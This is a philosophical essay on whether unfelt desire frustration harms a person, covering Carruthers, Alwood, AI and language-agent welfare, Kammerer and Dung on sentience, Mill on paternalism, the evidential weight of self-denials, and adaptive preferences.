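Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, shows that philosophers have used the constraint to express several different ideas. One is that people can't benefit from anything they are alienated from. He rejects this idea with the example of John, who is convinced that nothing can do him good unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets some ordinary thing he wanted, he agrees that he wanted it but insists that it does nothing for him. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, John is mistaken, and he may be mistaken every time. Alwood thinks every theory of welfare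 must allow for such people, because anyone can hold a false theory about what is good for him.

John's example supports Carruthers on one point, which is that Penelope may sincerely deny that the pins harm her and still be wrong, even though she is alienated from the desire. But her mistake would come from not feeling that anything is wrong, whereas John knows what he wants and has a bad theory of its value.

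Alwood favours a version about feeling, on which something can benefit a person only if it doesn't leave her cold. He takes this to mean that she must have some good feeling about it. Likewise, he thinks a person's life can get worse only if her experience gets worse. If so, Carruthers is wrong about both cases, since neither Penelope's pain nor the loss of Phenumb's boat makes their experience worse.

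In support, Alwood cites the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. This fits the woman on the rocket, whose statue is on another planet, but it fits Penelope less well because her frustration occurs in her own nervous system and affects what she does all day. He also borrows Kagan's idea that a person's welfare is a state of that person, so it can't change unless she does. But an unfelt frustration is a change in Penelope. To exclude it, Alwood must also claim that the change has to be one she could be aware of, which is very close to what he is trying to prove.

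Another question is when a good has to engage someone. Alwood notes that Willem van der Deijl, by considering this question, reached a similar view that the constraint gives desire theories little support. A boy who hates piano practice may be grateful for it at thirty. If it is enough that he eventually cares, a person can be indifferent to a good for years, and Penelope's present indifference to her pains less clearly rules out harm. If he has to care at every stage, the constraint excludes too much, including most of what parents make children do for their own good.

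### Agents with no conscious desires

Penelope is conscious, though not of this desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider whether anything could be good or bad for an agent that isn't conscious at all. They discuss language agents, which are computer programs that combine a language model with a written record of their goals, observations and plans. Researchers placed several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. On most functional accounts of desire, the agent wanted to hold the party. If getting what one wants is good for whoever wants it, then the party was good for the agent, even if the agent felt nothing.

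Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply to the obvious objection that only conscious beings have a welfare. They imagine giving a zombie, which has no experiences, a single unchanging experience of a plain white field. If satisfying its desires did it no good before, they argue, adding this experience would hardly change that, and neither would a constant mild pleasure. So if consciousness matters to welfare, it must matter through its connection with particular goods. They also ask why a person's welfare should depend on whether many parts of her mind can access a mental state. That question applies to Phenumb's desire for his boat as much as to a machine's desires.

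Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* (2026), agrees about the white field. He thinks constant pleasure would give the zombie a welfare, but its desires wouldn't count, because they would have nothing to do with the pleasure. If a future machine felt satisfaction whenever it achieved its aims, he would say that achieving them was good for it. He compares machines with plants. A plant can be healthy, and health may be a good thing to have, but that doesn't mean anything is good for the plant in the sense that matters.

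Veit then considers a man with an unconscious desire that he can never discover and whose satisfaction brings him no pleasure. Veit finds it deeply counterintuitive that this desire should affect the man's welfare. He says that only desires he has experienced at least once matter to his own welfare, because any others would be "completely alien to me as a subject".

Carruthers had predicted this reaction 27 years earlier. On his account, a desire that Veit had never felt would seem alien to him whether or not its frustration harmed him, so the reaction is not evidence either way. The rule that a person must have experienced the desire once also has an odd result. The man's wish to kill his boss counts towards his welfare if he felt it for a second before repressing it, but not if he repressed it a second earlier.

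But Veit need not rely on how the desire would seem to him. He could argue that welfare belongs to conscious subjects, and that a desire with no link to anyone's experience is not part of a subject's life. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, defends the first claim but not the second. He separates what makes someone better or worse off from what kinds of things can be better or worse off at all, and he argues that those things are the ones with a capacity for consciousness. He observes that it is strange to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether someone's life is going better than Microsoft's.

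Lee requires only the capacity for consciousness, so sleepers still have a welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being could then have a welfare without ever having an experience. Veit accepts this, and imagines scientists who copy a human being, keep the copy frozen and kill it five years later. He thinks the copy would have a welfare, at a level of zero.

On Lee's theory, Penelope has a welfare because she is conscious of other things, and her unfelt frustration may reduce it. Carruthers believed in 1999 that sheep have no conscious states. If he was right, then on Lee's theory sheep have no welfare, however many of their desires are frustrated. So someone could accept everything Carruthers says about Penelope and still reject his conclusion about animals.

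Penelope has conscious desires, and her unfelt desire seems foreign beside them. This matters to the argument about her denial, because the agent in Smallville, if it isn't conscious, has no conscious desires that could make another desire seem foreign. The agent can also say what it wants more easily than Ruth can, because its goals are sentences in its own files. If Phenumb's losses mattered because we can ask him about his projects, the agent's losses should matter too. Anyone who doubts that they do must think something besides his ability to answer makes Phenumb's losses matter.

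Mogensen would look for emotion, because he thinks welfare requires attraction and aversion. He notes that many theories tie emotions to the monitoring of bodily states, and that language models typically have no body to monitor. If those theories are right, most such agents lack the required attraction and aversion, even if they turn out to be conscious. But he suspects the theories may describe only how emotions arise in animals.

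### Kammerer, Dung and the value of feeling

Most resistance to counting Penelope's frustration as a harm comes from a conviction that feeling is what matters. François Kammerer challenged the basis for this conviction in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022). He argued that people believe consciousness has special value largely because of how their experiences seem to them in introspection. A toothache, for example, seems bad in a way that no unfelt process in the jaw could be. But introspection also makes experiences seem like more than physical processes in the brain. If the mind is entirely physical, as Kammerer assumes, introspection misleads people about what their experiences are. He concluded that introspection is too unreliable to support the belief that consciousness has special value.

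Leonard Dung replied in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) that introspection could be wrong about the nature of experience and still be right about its value. He argued that a physical theory of the mind gives no reason to expect mistakes about value. Someone can have false ideas about what a toothache is and still know that it's bad to have one. Kammerer answered in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) that Dung had not removed the problem.

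Whether Dung's reply to Kammerer works depends largely on why pain seems to matter so much. If pain seems to matter because it seems so unlike anything physical, then a mistake about whether it is physical will also affect judgements of its value, as Kammerer fears. If people can recognise that a toothache is bad without any view, even an implicit one, of what kind of thing it is, Dung's reply is a good one. It is hard to tell by introspection which is true, because the reliability of introspection is itself in dispute.

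Kammerer and Carruthers, in his discussion of Penelope, both deny that a person can settle what matters by looking inward, but they distrust introspection for different reasons. Kammerer thinks that it distorts the states people feel, while in Penelope's case it gives her no information about a state she doesn't feel. Even if Dung is entirely right about toothache, that doesn't help Penelope, because she could know that a felt pain is bad without knowing whether an unfelt frustration is bad too.

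If Kammerer is right, people lose one of their main reasons for thinking that only felt harms count. They would still need a reason to think that frustrating a desire is bad even when nothing is felt, and for that Carruthers relies mostly on his readers' sympathy for Phenumb.

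## When should others defer to an agent's judgement of its own welfare?

Even if Carruthers is right that frustration can be bad for someone who feels nothing, somebody still has to judge whether a particular person's frustration is bad for her, and how bad. Suppose Ruth has won her promotion, and part of her did want to fail. Her friends think winning made her worse off, and she says it didn't. Carruthers's argument gives her friends a reason not to treat her word as final, but no reason to treat their own judgement as final.

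### Three judgements

Her friends' claim combines three judgements: that Ruth has a wish to fail, that the wish is frustrated, and that its frustration is bad for her. Someone can be good at making one of these judgements and bad at the others. In Ruth's case the frustration is easy to judge, because everyone at the firm knows she got the job. It is harder in her brother's case, because it depends on whether their father approves of him, and their mother may know more about that than her brother does.

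People who overlook a desire may still be able to judge how much it matters once they learn of it. Suppose the brother learns at forty, from the phone calls and the violin, that he has always wanted their father's approval. Their father has just died without giving it. The brother needed his sister's help to discover the desire, but he can now consider how much it mattered to him. He knows which jobs abroad he turned down to stay close to home, and whether he would have given up his marriage for a word of praise, while his sister would have to guess at most of this. He may conclude that the approval mattered more than almost anything, or that he has managed well enough without it.

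Carruthers measures a desire's strength by what someone would give up to satisfy it. On this view, felt disappointment may be evidence that a desire is important, but it does not make the desire important. This helps the brother's case, because he feels no disappointment but still has evidence about what he would have given up. He could misjudge what he would have given up, as anyone could, but his failure to notice the desire is not by itself a reason to think that he will.

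Penelope is in a more difficult position. If someone convinces her that she wants the pain in her legs to stop, she may be able to tell how strong the desire is from how much trouble she takes to protect them. But she can't tell from this whether unfelt frustration is bad for anyone. Philosophers of welfare disagree about that, and having the pain herself doesn't help her settle it. Carruthers seems right that she is no better placed than an observer to answer this question. But she is no worse placed either, so the observer has no more reason to overrule her than she has to defer to him.

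### Knowing best and having the right to decide

A doctor may accept a patient's word that a bandage is too tight, because she can feel it and he can't. He may also accept her refusal of an operation he is sure would do her good, because it is her body. He defers to her knowledge about the bandage and to her right to decide about the operation. Carruthers's argument is only about knowledge. Even if Penelope has no special knowledge of whether her pains harm her, she still has the right to refuse treatment for them.

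John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), appeals to both grounds. He claims that the most ordinary man or woman has far better means than anyone else of knowing "his own feelings and circumstances". He adds that a person usually cares more about his own well-being than others do. A society that overrules him must rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit his case. Mill's claim about feelings does not obviously extend to desires that involve no feeling, so he could accept most of what Carruthers says about Penelope.

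Mill writes that the individual is "sovereign" over his own body and mind. Others may reason or plead with him for his own good, but not force him. Mill expects people to make mistakes after ignoring good advice, but thinks it would be a greater evil to let others impose their idea of what is good for them. He rests his case on what serves human interests in the long run, not on any abstract right, so it would be weaker if outsiders usually knew better and could be trusted to use their knowledge well. This would not be a problem for someone who thinks that people's lives belong to them whatever the results.

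Mill argues that an official may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. He sees no real infringement of liberty here, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the official, who knows more about its condition, should warn the man and let him choose, since only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Mill makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

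Paternalism is soft when someone interferes because a person doesn't know what she is doing, and hard when he overrides a choice she has made knowingly. Hidden desires can make hard paternalism look soft. Ruth's friends might reason that she doesn't really want the job, so withdrawing her application behind her back would infringe her liberty no more than an official would infringe a man's by pulling him off a collapsing bridge. But the man would presumably thank the official as soon as he learned that the bridge was collapsing, whereas Ruth might learn of her wish to fail and still want the job more. Her friends have time to tell her, and Mill would encourage them to do so, even if she didn't want to hear it, and then leave the decision to her.

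A person's right to decide what others do to her doesn't make her correct about her welfare or oblige anyone to agree with her. Suppose an accident injures Penelope's legs and hurts several other people. If she refuses a doctor's help, he should respect that. But if she wants help while insisting that her injured legs are doing her no harm, her right to refuse treatment has no bearing on how urgent her case is. The doctor has to compare her condition with the other patients', so he needs his own view of how badly off she is.

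### What is a denial worth?

How much weight a denial deserves depends on how often people deny things that are true of them. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 people have a hidden, frustrated desire, so the chance that a given person has one is 0.30 before anyone speaks. A researcher asks all 1,000 whether they have such a desire. Of the 700 who do not, 665 (95 per cent) deny having one and 35 wrongly say they do.

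If people are good at recognising these desires, perhaps only 10 per cent of those who have one will deny it. That makes 30 false denials out of 695 denials in all, so the chance that someone who denies having such a desire nevertheless has one is

0.30 × 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04.

A denial has lowered the chance that a person has the desire from 0.30 to about 0.04, so an observer should not ignore it. Now suppose that people who have such a desire deny it 80 per cent of the time. Of 905 denials, 240 are then false, and a denial lowers the chance only to about 0.27. People who deny the desire may be just as sincere as before, but their denials are much weaker evidence that they lack it.

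Even so, a denial does not make the desire more likely. It leaves an observer's estimate almost where it started, at less than one in three, and he needs other evidence to go further. If people with a hidden desire denied it 95 per cent of the time, as often as people without one, a denial would leave the chance at 0.30. Penelope's answer about harm is uninformative in the same way, because she would find no distress whether or not her frustration was bad for her.

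The calculation covers only whether the person has the desire and whether it is frustrated, so an observer who became certain of both would still have to decide whether the frustration was bad for the person. The real rates are also unknown. Psychologists have counted how often people miss a swapped photograph or give the wrong reason for a choice, but those figures don't show how often people deny a hidden desire.

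### Feelings that people fail to notice

Some psychologists have thought that people can't be wrong about whether they are happy. Michael Argyle wrote in a textbook, "If people say they are happy then they are happy." *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* (Skidelsky, 2014) quotes this and disagrees, arguing that happiness is partly a disposition, is directed at things in a person's life, and shows in public. A disposition may not reveal itself while a woman is examining her feelings. She may also be mistaken about what is making her happy, and her friends may see from her behaviour that she isn't happy.

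Daniel Haybron argues in *Do we know how happy we are?* that people may make widespread and serious mistakes about their own feelings, past and present. He calls this affective ignorance. A mood, for example, can affect the quality of someone's whole experience without her being able to detect it. Suppose Ruth has been tense since her promotion and is so used to it that tension feels normal. She might discover it only when it lifts on the third day of a holiday. Haybron concludes that people may be less competent at pursuing happiness than most of us believe, and that this raises difficult questions for political thought.

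Haybron (2022), in *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, discusses his theory that happiness consists largely of dispositions, such as a tendency to be in a relaxed or cheerful mood. If he is right, Ruth could accurately describe how she felt during every hour of her week and still be wrong about whether she is happy, because she hasn't noticed how little it would now take to upset her. A colleague who has seen her snap at someone over a missing stapler might be a better judge of whether she is happy.

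Haybron and Carruthers challenge different steps in a person's reasoning. When Ruth says the promotion has done her no harm, she may be reasoning from "I notice no distress" to "I feel no distress", and then to "I am unharmed". Haybron gives her a reason to doubt the first step. A friend can help her check it by mentioning that she has been clenching her jaw since March. Carruthers questions the second step, where a friend can't help in the same way, because Penelope has no overlooked feeling to point out.

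Skidelsky thinks people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness in general. But he observes that anyone who says so must already have a measure of happiness that doesn't depend on what people report. Anyone who calls people unreliable needs such a measure too. Ruth's friends can't claim that people deny 80 per cent of their hidden desires unless somebody has found those desires by another method and counted the denials.

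Writers on AI welfare face the same problem with what language models report about themselves. David Reinstein (2026), in *The "talker–feeler gap"*, suggests that even if something in an AI system had feelings, the part that produces the text might have no access to them. He compares the system to a device that a programmer, Sam, has built to please its users. If a user asks whether Sam is happy, the device may answer fluently without any access to how Sam feels, and it would not be lying. Reinstein, who says he is neither a philosopher of mind nor a computer scientist, is fairly confident that current models' reports about feelings are weak evidence. He makes the stronger claim that nobody may ever be able to tell whether an AI's experiences are good or bad. Plunkett and colleagues could check their models' reports against weights they had set themselves, but they had no comparable record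 of any feelings, so their success does not answer Reinstein's argument.

### Informed and autonomous judgements

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to specify when a person's judgement of her own life is authoritative. According to Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008), Sumner thinks a life goes well for someone if she finds it satisfying and her assessment is informed and autonomous. Her assessment is informed if learning more would not change it, and autonomous if her values are not the product of something like indoctrination or exploitation.

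Sumner requires an agent's judgement of its welfare to be informed because of cases like the deceived businessman. He believes that his family loves him and his firm is thriving, but his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him only so that they can borrow the car, and his partner is embezzling from the company. His judgement that his life is going well therefore rests on false beliefs about it. If he learned the truth, he might decide that his life had been a farce, or he might say that they had cheated him but he had a great time anyway. Sumner doesn't think either reaction is the correct one, and leaves it to the businessman to decide.

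By this standard, Ruth's friends should tell her what they have noticed and then ask her again. If she considers the evidence, accepts that she wanted to fail, and still says that she has lost nothing by succeeding, they can no longer object that she doesn't know about the wish. If she changes her mind, her first answer was not authoritative. Her friends help her recognise the desire, and she judges how much it matters. Working out for themselves what she would say if she knew is a poor substitute for asking her.

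Penelope could say she is unharmed both before and after learning of her desire. Sumner would agree, partly because she says so and partly because he thinks something can make a person's life better or worse only if it enters her experience, which the frustration of Penelope's desire doesn't.

Petersen doubts that information is always necessary. He imagines a man who points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. You have never felt worse, but the gun was a toy. Since your misery depended on a false belief, Sumner's theory implies that it did not make your life go worse at the time, which is hard to believe. The example suggests that people need information for only some judgements about their welfare. You can know that those ten seconds were dreadful without knowing whether the gun was real, but the businessman can't know whether he has the marriage he wanted without knowing what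 his wife has been doing.

Petersen also complains that Sumner doesn't make clear which of a person's later, informed assessments is authoritative. Ruth's brother might shrug off their father's silence at forty and grieve over it at sixty, without having learned any new facts in between. People may also prefer not to know. Petersen suggests that more people would accept that the businessman's life went well if he had not wanted to risk his happiness by finding out. If Ruth preferred not to hear her friends' theories about her, her friends would have to weigh that wish against the value of an informed answer.

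Jennifer Hawkins raises a more general problem in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*. Anyone who bases welfare on a person's attitudes has to separate the sound attitudes from the flawed ones, and it is hard to do this while leaving the person with ultimate authority. If Ruth's friends decide which of her attitudes count, they have taken over much of that authority. Hawkins also thinks Sumner concentrates on the social origins of values and overlooks attitudes with deep psychological roots, which can cause just as much trouble. Nobody has exploited or indoctrinated Ruth, but if she has felt since childhood that she doesn't deserve success, her calm acceptance of failure would be open to doubt. Greg Bognar thinks Sumner leaves too much to the individual, and argues in *Authentic Happiness* (2010) that Sumner's conditions commit him to an extreme form of subjectivism.

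### Wants shaped by poor options

Sumner added the requirement of autonomy because some people seem to have adjusted their expectations to bad circumstances. A hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife may claim to be satisfied, but Sumner says people hesitate to believe them because they may never have had the chance to form their own values. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that poor options have shaped. In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Gilabert describes Jon Elster's view that these preferences can arise when people in subordinate positions lower their aspirations to avoid the frustration of aiming at things they think they can't have.

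An adaptive preference is different from a hidden desire. A woman who gave up hope of going to university may now say that she is content at home. If she still has an unfelt desire to study, Carruthers could say that this desire is frustrated. But she may have stopped wanting to study, in which case anyone who thinks she is badly off needs a different reason. Gilabert offers one: he thinks that certain goods benefit people who have reason to want them, even if they don't want them. An observer who assumes that every contented person has a hidden desire will misunderstand those who have lost the desire.

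Conscious ambitions can be adaptive too. Gilabert thinks workers stay in bad conditions partly because they believe a person's worth depends on winning competitions. If Ruth wants her promotion because she has absorbed that belief, her ambition may be less autonomous than her wish to fail, even though she regards only the ambition as her own.

Observers can also wrong people by doubting them. Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. The woman at home may have compared her life carefully with the alternatives, which she knows better than any visitor. If a researcher puts her answer down to her upbringing without asking about her reasons, he treats her as a product of her society whose view of it isn't worth hearing, and he may be discarding his best evidence. With the invented figures, if he assumes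 that women like her deny their frustrations 80 per cent of the time rather than 10 per cent, he will think she is about six times as likely to be frustrated, even though her answer is the same.

Gilabert takes seriously the worry that his approach could encourage authoritarianism and paternalism. He says the criticism he proposes should help people reflect on their own attitudes and correct them for themselves. He also notes Sally Haslanger's point that oppressed people's claims are not always true, so taking their testimony seriously doesn't require believing all of it. The researcher could ask the woman why she is content and what she would do if she had the money for a degree. He should be prepared to ask a contented professor similar questions, since the professor's wants may also have adapted to his circumstances.

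### When every denial counts as confirmation

If Ruth admits that she wanted to fail, her friends may take this as confirmation, and if she denies it, they may take the force of her denial as a sign of how badly she needs to hide it. Critics of psychoanalysis have long complained about reasoning like this. If Ruth's friends will draw the same conclusion whatever she says, her answer can't be evidence for it.

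A denial is evidence of a hidden desire only if people who have the desire deny it more often than people who don't, and in that case an admission is evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 per cent of people with a hidden desire deny it, compared with 95 per cent of people without one. A denial would then raise the chance that someone has the desire from 0.30 to about 0.31, and an admission would lower it to about 0.08. So a friend who takes Ruth's protests as a sign that she wanted to fail should become less confident of this when she gives in and agrees.

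The friend might say instead that it matters how Ruth denies it. Perhaps people get angry if they have something to hide and laugh if they don't. That could be true, and a psychologist could test it. But the friend has to commit to this theory before she hears Ruth's answer, and if Ruth laughs, she must count that against it. She should also listen to what Ruth says. If Ruth points out that she was ill when her first application was due, or that the director quarrels with every candidate, her friends can check whether that's true, and they shouldn't dismiss it as an excuse.

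Ruth's friends could also test the interpretation without relying on her answer. If she wants to fail, she should find new ways of failing when the old ones are no longer available. Before she next applies for a promotion, her friends could write down a prediction, such as that she will spoil the interview if a colleague hands in her form on time. If she does well whenever her workload is light and badly whenever it is heavy, however the application is handled, overwork explains her record better and they should give up their theory.

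The way the friends interpret people needs testing too. Someone could show them the records of several employees who had each missed three promotions, some only because the firm lost their applications. If the friends found a wish to fail even in the employees whose applications were lost, they would probably have found one in Ruth whatever she wanted.

It is harder to say what would count against the claim that Ruth's frustration is bad for her. Her friends might concede that she sleeps well, enjoys the new job, knows about her old wish to fail and would make the same choice again, but still insist that she is worse off because the wish went unfulfilled. They would then be defending a theory of welfare rather than interpreting Ruth, and she is as entitled as they are to argue about whether that theory is true.
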